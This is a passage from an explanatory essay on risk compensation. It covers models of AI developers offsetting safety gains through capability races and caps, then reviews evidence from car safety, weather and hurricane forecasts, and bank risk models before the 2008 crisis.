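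Developers now seem to be holding back enough for some compensation to happen, though the size of the offset is unknown. The evidence doesn't show that they are in the part of the model where safety work backfires. For that, they would have to be far below the capability they would choose if they had no safety concerns. A few pauses don't show this, and a developer that says it would slow down if others did has not necessarily slowed down.

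### Better foresight in the model

Being able to predict what a system will do is one kind of safety gain, but whether it has the same effect as S depends on which systems the predictions help with.

Suppose a developer with k = 1 can build a modest system with C = 1 or an ambitious one with C = 9. The chance of survival is 90% with the modest system and 10% with the ambitious one. The modest system has an expected utility of 1.8 and the ambitious one 1, so the developer builds the modest one.

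If better forecasts raise only the modest system's chance of survival, to 99%, the developer still builds it and the risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to 1%. But if they raise only the ambitious system's chance of survival, from 10% to 30%, its expected utility rises to 3, so the developer switches to it and the risk rises from 10% to 70%. In the earlier warning example, a good warning similarly led to accidents by making it worthwhile to act.

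So foresight is safer when it prevents accidents in systems people would use anyway than when it makes a much more powerful system barely acceptable. Trammell draws this conclusion about safety work in general, but only as one consideration among several. One reason to work on the most capable systems anyway is that fewer people may already be doing so.

A forecast can also reveal a danger that the developer had missed. Suppose k is 1 and the true value of S is 2, but the developer thinks it is 4. It chooses C = 3, thinking the chance of survival is 47%, but the chance is actually 22%. If a test reveals the mistake, the developer cuts C to 1 and the chance of survival rises to 61%, even though S is still 2.

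A more accurate estimate of S can also lower the chance of survival. If S is 4 but the developer thinks it is 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 78%. Once it learns the truth, it raises C to 3 and survival falls to 47%. Wilde explained the rise in accidents in Sweden and Iceland the same way.

Trammell points out that a mistaken developer doesn't necessarily compensate more. If it always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, then with k = 0 it chooses C = 2S, and survival is 14% whatever S is. The mistake lowers survival without changing how much of a safety gain the developer cancels. Compensation grows when the developer overestimates the improvement itself. In the extreme case where it thinks S has risen from 2 to 4 but S is still 2, survival falls from 61% to 22%.

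### Competitors

Competition gives a developer another reason to want capability, since being slightly ahead may bring much larger profits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it has to give up to get ahead.

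*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had chosen it. But companies may behave differently from people playing a game in an experiment.

Information has nearly the opposite effect in other models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises one in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees a win.

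Part of the disagreement may come from what the teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, each team makes one decision, so no team can slow down on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that keeping both firms at a safe pace is harder if they can hide their newest systems until deployment. A firm that can hide its systems for longer can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts.

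Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 model, in *Racing to Ruin*, is less encouraging about transparency. It assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm is unsure whether its competitor is the kind that will never stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Even faster news makes an early stop possible again.

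### Lower danger or faster safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also shows that different kinds of safety gain can have opposite effects. In the model, safety research sets a capability threshold that rises at a constant speed. There is no risk of disaster at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms can keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or race ahead as fast as possible.

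In the simplest version, the hazard rate, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, is the same everywhere above the threshold. Let g be the speed of the threshold as a share of the firms' top speed. Let α be how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β how quickly it shrinks as its competitor's capability grows. Then the results are:

- If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.
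- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.
- In between, both are equilibria, and what happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard rate above the threshold is 1.2, firms that start at the threshold can pace and face no risk. If a safety improvement cuts that rate to 0.4, a third of its original level, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. If both then race forever, a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

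But if safety research also speeds up, so that g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard rate of 0.4 is now above both, so pacing is an equilibrium again. Firms give up less growth by waiting for safety research when it moves faster. Better foresight could have either effect. It might make going beyond what safety researchers understand less dangerous, or it might help them understand more in the same time.

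### Cheaper inputs

Developers also respond when the things they need become cheaper. In Jensen and colleagues' model, identical developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

and performance grows with the compute spent on it to the power β. A is a constant, α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute (α has a different meaning here from the one above), and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance grows. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

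A developer with twice as much compute for both safety and performance multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both 0.5 and θ = 2, this is about 0.71, so the odds fall even though the developer has doubled its safety spending. With θ = 0.5, it is about 1.19, and the odds improve. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model for many combinations of values, which isn't a proof. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can be careful without falling behind, but that a smaller subsidy may do harm.

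Like cheaper compute, better forecasting could improve both safety and performance, because predicting the consequences of actions well helps with both. If so, the effect on risk depends on which it improves more.

### How large might the offset be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies race through this period in 18 months, putting half of their compute into capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these numbers from a published scenario and his own assumptions, so they aren't estimates of the real risk.

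In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't change speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the companies' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

This offset is much smaller than in Trammell's basic model, probably because the companies in Gan's model can choose only how fast to reach a fixed level of capability, so they can't use a safety gain to aim for a higher one. They are also already racing, which leaves them less restraint to give up. Gan's offset would be too low if safer methods also led companies to build systems they would otherwise never have built.

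### Caps and evaluations

The most direct remedy, which Trammell suggests, is to combine safety work with a cap on capability or deployment. A legal cap works like the limit of 4 in the table above. At S = 10, that limit raises the chance of survival from 41% to 67%, and further safety work raises it more because the developer can't respond by raising C. A cap only has an effect if it is below the level the developer would otherwise choose.

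When companies compete, the cap also has to apply to all of them. In Gan's model, the common rule that maximizes the companies' joint profits cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute and the risk to 6%, but lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down somewhat, but the risk is still 57%. A common rule that can delay progress by at most 12 months lowers the risk to 47%. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Critics of the calls for slower development also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

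Evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it might fail, are another remedy. They help when developers are too optimistic, like the one that thought S was 4 when it was 2. If developers are too pessimistic, accurate evaluations will encourage them to take more risk. But the commenter who replied to Trammell about restraint gave a reason to expect evaluations to help even if developers are right on average. When developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one is likely to press ahead while the others hold back. Evaluations that bring their estimates closer together would make that developer more cautious, and the commenter thought much of today's technical safety work already helps in this way.

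## Do people take more risk when warnings and forecasts improve?

Nobody has measured how much of a safety gain AI developers offset by taking more risk. But researchers have studied the same question in drivers for fifty years, and more recently in farmers and people in the path of dangerous weather. The driving studies are only indirect evidence about forecasts because they mostly concern protection.

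### Car safety rules

In the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without these features. He fitted a statistical model to the years before the rules, predicting the death rate from factors such as drinking, speed, income and the number of young drivers, and then projected it forward. Deaths were about as high as projected. The result he was most confident of was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

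In Peltzman's claim of full offset, the people who gained and the people who lost were different. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the field, reports that Peltzman found deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians and accidents causing property damage became more common. His explanation was that drivers who felt protected drove faster, while people outside the car had no new protection.

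The estimated offset depends on the projection of how many people would have died without the new equipment. Suppose engineers expect the equipment to cut deaths by 20%, and 50,000 people die after it is introduced. If 50,000 would have died without it, the offset is 100%. If 60,000 would have died, the equipment saved 10,000 of the 12,000 lives that engineers expected, and the offset is 17%.

Later researchers who changed the data or the model mostly found a smaller offset. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and allowed for heavier cars, more trucks and a different mix of roads. They found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too little to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model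 with richer data and found little or no offset. However, in *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) concluded that the offset was important, though they couldn't estimate it precisely.

Most of the tests that Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) surveyed had found some offset, but they used national or state totals, which can't show whether the people who got safer cars are the ones who started driving worse.

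There is better evidence that car safety measures shift some harm to people outside the car than that drivers' extra risk-taking cancels the whole benefit. Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin found that deaths and serious injuries among car drivers then fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause. Evans and Graham studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths of car occupants by about 8%. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another reason, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. Vrolix chose these studies to support the idea of offsetting behaviour, so they probably make such findings look more common than they are.

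All of these studies measured average harm as deaths and injuries, and none measured how people drove. Road deaths come one or two at a time, so the totals provide no evidence about rare, very large losses.

### Anti-lock brakes

Brakes resemble forecasts more than seat belts do, because they help a driver avoid the crash. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the best-known test, the German taxi study mentioned earlier. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983.

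The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily be chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, wandered more within their lanes and more often forced someone else to take evasive action. In another year of records from the same company, the two groups had the same overall accident rate, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. This is good evidence that riskier driving fully offset the benefit of the brakes, because random assignment kept careless drivers from choosing the better brakes. The study measured exposure, through speed and driving style, as well as average harm, but a single taxi company has too few fatal crashes for the study to measure the effect on the worst accidents.

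Ordinary drivers may respond less. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent people instrumented cars for two months, with anti-lock brakes for one month and conventional brakes for the other. It found no significant difference in speed, following distance or overtaking. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (Sagberg and colleagues, 1997) found that Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, 2.2 seconds behind it instead of 2.8. They drove no faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense.

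Accident counts can stay the same after a safety improvement even if drivers take no more risk. In a US study by Evans and Gerrish, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase probably has little to do with recklessness, since a car that stops faster is easier to hit from behind. On dry roads, though, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit the car in front, which is hard to explain unless their drivers went faster or followed more closely.

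Anti-lock brakes may also have changed which kinds of crashes happen. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead found no net change in the risk of crashing, but cars with anti-lock brakes were 36% more likely to run off the road. In the US, Farmer and colleagues found that these cars had fewer crashes that killed people outside the car but 24% more that killed someone inside it. The overall risk of crashing can therefore stay the same while a more dangerous kind of crash becomes more common. Drivers may have taken more risks, but they may also have steered off the road because anti-lock brakes let them steer while braking hard. A later US study found that most of these increases had disappeared, although the increase in rollovers remained.

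### Racing drivers

Stock car racing avoids some problems with road data. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) covers races from 1972 to 1993. Drivers became more reckless and had more accidents, but total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), so the recklessness offset only part of the benefit of safer cars.

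Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later safety rule in the same sport. The rule led to more accidents on the track and, as with pedestrians, put people outside the cars at greater risk, in this case spectators and pit crew.

Andrew Maness studied 662 races between 1994 and 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increases recklessness by up to 3.8%, as quoted by the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). The response seems to have been stronger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so the response fully offset the safety gains.

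Racing drivers are paid to go fast and are probably more willing than most people to risk a crash, so these results are better treated as an upper range than as typical. The studies measured accidents and injuries, so they provide little evidence about disasters such as a car going into the crowd.

### When people compensate

In the studies that Vrolix reviewed, the offset ranges from almost none to full. It is usually partial for seat belts and close to full for anti-lock brakes. Several researchers, including Sagberg and colleagues, have concluded that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. One reason is that drivers notice better brakes every time they use them but may never find out what an airbag does. The evidence on airbags is mixed, however. In two of the four periods it covered, one US study found more injury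 claims after carmakers introduced airbags, and it found no effect in the other two.

Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention in 2000, surveyed the debate. He gave four conditions that make compensation likely:

- People can see the safety measure.
- It affects them, by changing how they do the activity or how dangerous it seems.
- They have a motive to change their behaviour.
- They have enough control to change it.

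A forecast can only help people who have seen it, but its accuracy is much harder to see. A driver feels new brakes at the first red light, whereas a skipper whose storm warnings have become twice as reliable may need dozens of trips to notice. People may therefore respond late to a real improvement, or respond to one that has only been advertised.

The second condition is almost always met too, because forecasts are meant to change how dangerous an action seems. Whether the other two are met depends on the activity. The fishing skipper meets both. A ferry captain with a fixed timetable has little control, and someone who hears that tomorrow will be dangerously hot gains little by spending more time outdoors.

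Like Trammell, the traffic researcher Rune Elvik expects people to compensate more when a safety measure addresses a danger that was already holding them back. Forecasts often address such dangers, and they prevent accidents rather than make them less severe. People would therefore probably compensate more for a forecast than for a seat belt, at least where they want to do more of the risky activity.

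### Early information on the road

Among traffic measures that give people earlier warning, the closest to a pure forecast is a flashing green light, which warns drivers that the signal is about to turn amber. Hakkert and Mahalel found that crashes increased after Israel introduced it, even though it should help drivers decide whether to stop. Drivers' responses therefore more than offset any safety benefit. Some apparently sped up to get through before the light changed. A later study that filmed drivers found that the warning also encouraged people to decide early to go, and when some of them then changed their minds and braked, the car behind ran into them. So part of the harm came from hurried decisions, and drivers following each other could respond to the same forecast in opposite ways.

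Drivers approached an unguarded railway crossing faster after their view of the track improved, with no measurable safety benefit. Ward and Wilde measured speeds there before and after the change, and at another crossing where nothing changed. The view improved at only one crossing, and the researchers measured speed and safety margins rather than accidents, which are rare at any one crossing.

Street lights had a much better result. In Norway, Assum and colleagues recorded the speeds of 273,780 vehicles before and after a road got lights. People drove faster, said they were less alert and drifted more within their lanes. But in a review of many lighting projects, Elvik found that lights cut fatal accidents in darkness by 64%, injury accidents by 28% and accidents with only property damage by 17%. About a fifth of the individual estimates showed an increase in accidents, so lights don't help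 everywhere.

Lights worked and the reflector posts in Finland didn't, although drivers sped up in both cases. A likely reason is that posts only mark where the road goes, which makes it easier to drive fast, while lights also reveal things a driver might hit, such as pedestrians, animals and parked cars.

Painted crosswalks are a weaker kind of warning that shows where pedestrians are likely to be. In San Diego, Herms found that cars hit pedestrians about twice as often on painted crosswalks as on unpainted ones, after adjusting for how many people used each. A larger study by Zegeer and colleagues compared 1,000 marked crossings with 1,000 unmarked ones in 30 US cities. On two-lane roads, the paint made no difference. On roads with more lanes and over 10,000 vehicles a day, marked crossings had more crashes, including more that killed or seriously injured someone. One explanation is that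 pedestrians trust the paint and, once the first car has stopped, don't check whether another is coming in the next lane. If so, they are overestimating a very small safety gain, the mistake that did the most damage in the developer model.

### Radar at sea

Ship radar is a well-known example. A ship without radar has to slow down in fog because the crew may not see another ship until it is too late to turn. Radar lets the crew detect the other ship from miles away, which gives them a reason to keep up their speed.

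In July 1956 the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* sank after the Swedish liner *Stockholm* hit it in fog off Massachusetts. The *Andrea Doria* had been travelling at nearly full speed. Officers on each ship had seen the other on radar but misjudged what it would do. The radar showed the other ship's present position, so the officers had to forecast its movements themselves.

The collision shows that a crew with radar could keep up a dangerous speed in fog. It doesn't show that radar made collisions more common, or that crews generally cancelled its benefits by taking more risk. Collisions lead to inquiries, but nobody investigates the ships that passed safely because they had radar. Estimating the offset would require collision rates per voyage in fog with and without radar, which a list of famous accidents can't provide.

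### Monsoon forecasts

The best experiment on a forecast was done with farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India. The monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain there, and its start date varies a lot, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. Farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know when it will start. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research forecasts the date about 40 days ahead. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, reports that the forecast was right in each of the previous ten years, and about 73% of the time when tested on the past fifty years.

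Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers planted more land and spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser when the forecast monsoon was more favourable than they had expected. When it was less favourable, they planted less and did more business outside farming. Across everyone who got the forecast, an index of welfare rose by a small amount, 0.06 standard deviations.

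The study measured exposure unusually directly. Good news led farmers to put more at stake and bad news to put less, as one would expect of rational people with a useful forecast. Insurance, by contrast, encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more but didn't help them choose when to do so, according to the University of Chicago. Protection gives people a reason to take more risk in good and bad years alike, while a forecast can lead them to take most of the extra risk in good years.

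But good news raised farm profits only for farmers who escaped flooding. The forecast predicts when the rains will begin but doesn't warn of floods, so a farmer who plants more because of it has more to lose if one comes. Assessing tail risk requires knowing whether floods cost these farmers more than they would have without the forecast, and an average welfare index doesn't show that. A forecast that is right 73% of the time will also be wrong about one year in four, and farmers who trust it may lose more in those years.

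### Heat and cold

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) is the largest study of forecasts and deaths, covering the continental United States from 2005 to 2017. It matched every recorded death with the local temperature and the forecast issued the day before, then compared days with the same temperature but different forecasts. Any difference in deaths between those days should come from how people responded to the forecast.

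On days with a forecast above 30°C (averaged over day and night), each degree by which the forecast was too cool led to 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people over the next six days, or about 3% of the deaths on an average day. Forecasts that were too hot made no clear difference. On freezing days, forecasts that were too warm led to extra deaths.

More accurate forecasts save lives because the errors don't cancel out. Forecasts that are too cool lead to deaths, and forecasts that are too hot don't save enough lives to offset them. Shrader and colleagues estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year.

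On very hot days, a forecast one degree higher also led people to spend 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on housework, even though the actual temperature was the same. The heat forecast therefore made people more cautious, unlike the storm forecast, which made the skipper less cautious.

The 2,200 figure leaves out one kind of risk compensation. Shrader and colleagues separate two effects of better accuracy. The first is that people make fewer mistakes because fewer forecasts are wrong. The second is that people who know the forecasts have improved may take fewer precautions in general. They measure the first and argue from theory that the second is very small. Someone who weighs costs against benefits will add precautions until

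cost of a little more precaution = reduction in the chance of death × value of life

A person who values her life at $10 million will keep spending on precautions until another dollar would cut her chance of dying by less than one in ten million. So if a better forecast then leads her to spend a dollar less, her risk hardly rises.

This argument seems reasonable for staying indoors on a hot day, which is a minor inconvenience compared with dying. It is less convincing when precaution means giving up something valuable. The skipper who stays in harbour loses a day's catch, so he stops taking precautions while much of the risk remains. The Munich taxi drivers also seem to have given up more safety than the argument predicts.

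Shrader and colleagues also found a sign that people rely more on forecasts that are usually right. In counties with more accurate forecasts, an error of a given size tended to kill more people, although the county estimates are noisy. If errors became half as large, for example, but people trusted the forecast more and each degree of error killed 50% more people, deaths from errors would fall by 25% instead of 50%. The added trust would offset half the benefit of the better forecast. On the rare day when the forecast missed by as much as it used to, 50% more people would die. The study doesn't measure such rare large losses separately.

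### Hurricanes

Hurricanes are rare and very costly, so the evidence on them is the most relevant to tail risk. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studies the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental US between 2005 and 2022. Forecasts changed how much the federal government spent on protection. A county with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more than one with a forecast of weaker winds.

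For a given hurricane, underestimating the wind speed in the forecast by 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) increased damage in a county by $220 million, or more than $5,500 per person. A federal programme to improve the forecasts began in 2007. According to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, the typical error in wind speed fell from between 13 and 20 mph before the programme to between 9 and 13 mph from 2013 onwards. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements cut the total cost of hurricanes, including the cost of precautions, by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm.

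This is strong evidence that better forecasts reduce losses where people already live, but it doesn't rule out the slower response that would matter most for risk compensation. If people trust warnings more, they may build more houses on the coast or put off strengthening the ones they have, and the next large storm would then do more damage. Molina and Rudik compare storms with larger and smaller forecast errors, so their method wouldn't detect this. They also measured the average cost of hurricanes and didn't examine whether the very worst ones had become more or less costly.

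### Where forecasts helped

Leaving out radar, for which there are no accident rates, there are eight cases in which people got earlier or better information.

| Information | What people did | Average harm | Evidence on severe losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflector posts | Drove faster in the dark | No fall, perhaps a rise | None |
| Street lights | Drove faster, paid less attention | Fell | Fatal accidents fell most |
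| Flashing green light | Some sped up, some braked late | Rose | None |
| View of a railway crossing | Drove faster | No measurable change | None |
| Painted crosswalks | Perhaps checked less carefully | Rose on busy multi-lane roads | More deaths and serious injuries on those roads |
| Monsoon forecasts | Planted more after good news, less after bad | Welfare rose slightly | Profits rose only without flooding |
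| Temperature forecasts | Took less leisure when heat was forecast | Falls as accuracy improves | None |
| Hurricane forecasts | Spent more on protection | Fell by 19% | Average cost of large storms only |

Harm clearly fell in three of the eight cases, and in five people did more of the activity or did it faster. Riskier behavior seems to have more than offset the safety benefit of the flashing green light and the crosswalks on busy roads, and may have done the same for the reflector posts. These are all small traffic measures, and researchers interested in compensation are more likely to have written about them, so the proportions don't show how often forecasts in general increase harm.

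Whether people wanted to do more of the risky activity explains much of the difference. People had no reason to seek out extreme heat or hurricanes, so they used the forecasts to protect themselves, which saved lives and money. Drivers wanted to get somewhere, and they used some of the information to get there sooner. Farmers also did more after good forecasts, but forecasts helped them see when to hold back too.

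The weather studies are much larger than the traffic studies but worse at detecting compensation, because they estimate the harm that forecast errors cause and so miss anything people do over the years because they have come to trust the forecast. The traffic studies can detect changes in behaviour, but only in activities where one mistake kills a few people at most. None of the studies in either group tests whether a better forecast makes very large losses more likely.

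## Did better risk models make banks take larger risks?

Many banks use a forecast to decide how much they may risk. The usual forecast is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. It became the industry standard during the 1990s, according to Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*. From January 1998, large banks could use it to calculate how much capital they needed against market losses. Capital is money from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do.

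### A $10 million limit

Suppose a trading desk may hold any position whose value at risk over one day is at most $10 million. Volatility here means the standard deviation of daily returns. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average close to zero, the market falls by more than 2.33 times its volatility on 1% of days. So the desk can hold at most

largest position = $10m / (2.33 × forecast volatility)

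| Forecast daily volatility | Largest position | Loss the desk should exceed on 1% of days | Loss if the market falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $143m | $10m | $14m |
| 2% | $215m | $10m | $21m |
| 1% | $429m | $10m | $43m |

When the forecast falls from 2% to 1%, the desk can double its position without breaking its limit. Its value at risk is still $10 million, but a 10% fall would cost it $43 million instead of $21 million.

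Whether the desk has become riskier depends on whether its volatility forecast captures the chance of a crash. If returns really follow the bell curve and volatility has halved, doubling the position exactly offsets the lower volatility, and the desk's chances of every size of loss are the same as before. But with 1% volatility, the bell curve makes a 10% fall practically impossible, and real markets sometimes crash with little warning. If the chance of a crash hasn't changed, the doubled position doubles what the desk loses in one. A repeat of the 23% fall of October 1987 would cost it about $99 million instead of $49 million.

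A better risk model sometimes forecasts more risk than the old one did. Suppose a desk wants to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. Volatility is 1% on half of all days and 3% on the other half, but the desk's old model always forecasts 2%. The desk therefore holds $215 million every day and loses more than $10 million on about 3% of days, nearly all of them volatile ones. With a new model that can distinguish the two kinds of day, the desk holds $429 million on calm days and $143 million on volatile ones, and it meets its 1% target. A crash on a volatile day now costs a third less than before, but a crash on a calm day costs twice as much. The new model clearly reduces the number of ordinary bad days, but its effect on the worst day depends on whether crashes tend to start when markets are calm.

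### Limiting how often losses happen

A value-at-risk limit restricts how often a big loss happens but not how big it is. Basak and Shapiro worked out what a fully informed investor does under such a limit and found that he can lose more in the worst cases than he would without it.

In their model, the investor can insure against any state of the market at the end of the year. He must keep the chance of ending below a floor, say 90% of his starting wealth, to 1% or less. Insurance against the worst states costs the most relative to the chance of needing it, because a dollar is worth most when everyone is short of money. So the cheapest way to obey the limit is to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst 1% of states uninsured. Paying for this insurance reduces his wealth in all the other states, so he ends up poorer in the worst ones than if he had bought none.

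One of their illustrations uses an investor who would follow the Kelly rule if he had no limit. Under their formulas, he would then have about a 28% chance of losing more than a tenth of his wealth, and he would lose 60% of it on average in the worst 1% of outcomes. The limit cuts the 28% chance to 1%, but it raises his average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes to about 65%. With the limit, he either keeps at least 90 cents of each dollar or ends up with about 40 cents or less.

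The limit can also make him take more risk along the way. If the market has done badly and he is close to missing the floor, he puts more into stocks than he would without a limit, hoping to get back above the floor. If the market gets much worse, he gives up on the floor and goes back to his usual holding.

The investor knows all the probabilities, so none of this comes from overconfidence. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses below the floor instead, so that every extra dollar lost counts toward the limit. Under that rule, the investor does better in the worst states than he would with no limit, and he never holds more stocks.

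These are theoretical results, and some later models are more favourable to value at risk. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows prices to jump, and finds that the investor then moves towards insuring against all bad states, which eases the problem. However, an investor who ignores jumps breaks the limit. Results also differ on how these limits affect everyone else. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors with such limits make falling markets more volatile and rising ones less so. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, finds that these investors tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intend, though with undesirable effects in some cases. All of these models compare having a limit with not having one, so they don't directly test whether a more accurate forecast leads to larger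 losses.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Basak and Shapiro suggest that their result may help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Many of these firms appeared to be using value at risk. The most famous was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, both Nobel laureates in economics.

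The fund looked for pairs of similar securities whose prices had drifted slightly apart, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The gap usually closed, so each trade looked safe but earned little, and the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had roughly $25 of assets for each dollar of its own money, so a 4% fall in the value of those assets would wipe it out. After Russia defaulted, investors everywhere wanted safe securities that were easy to sell, and price gaps that had seemed unrelated widened together. In September, fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

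The fund's partners understood risk models as well as anyone, so expertise is not enough to prevent a disaster. But it is hard to know whether the models made them take more risk. With cruder models, they might have borrowed less, or borrowed just as much and failed sooner.

### When lenders respond to the model

US mortgages provide better evidence, because researchers can follow thousands of loans. In the years before the 2008 crisis, lenders increasingly sold subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) to investors instead of keeping them. Investors and rating agencies estimated the risk with statistical models that used recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

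A loan officer can often find out more than this. She might learn that a borrower is likely to lose his job, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of a house. If the lender keeps the loan, it has a reason to pay her to find out. If it plans to sell the loan, it can't prove to the buyer what she learned and won't get a better price, so it may not pay her to look.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Ten of them have a 50% chance of defaulting, which a good loan officer would notice, and the other 90 have a 4% chance. If the lender turns the ten away, 4% of its loans default, and a model fitted to those loans will predict 4% for anyone with that score. If the lender then stops checking and lends to everyone, 8.6% default, because the model was fitted only to applicants who had passed the check.

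Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. They fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans. The model underpredicted defaults on later loans, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of them. In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues report that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, by which time lenders had largely stopped using anything else they knew about a borrower.

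Falling house prices don't fully explain the errors, because the model also predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans, about half of the error remained. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the house's value, or little paperwork, for whom a loan officer's knowledge matters most. As a check, they fitted the model to part of the early period and used it on loans from 1999 and 2000, and the errors averaged close to zero. This is strong evidence that lenders' behaviour changed, although it doesn't show how much of the change came from trust in the models and how much from the chance to sell loans at all.

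Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns in past data can break down once people change their behaviour. The lending case differs from the skipper's because he carries the risk himself, whereas the investors relied on the forecast and the lenders took the extra risk on their behalf.

### How structured credit enlarged small errors

Banks then turned these risky loans into securities that looked much safer. They pooled many loans and sold ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if a large part of the pool fails.

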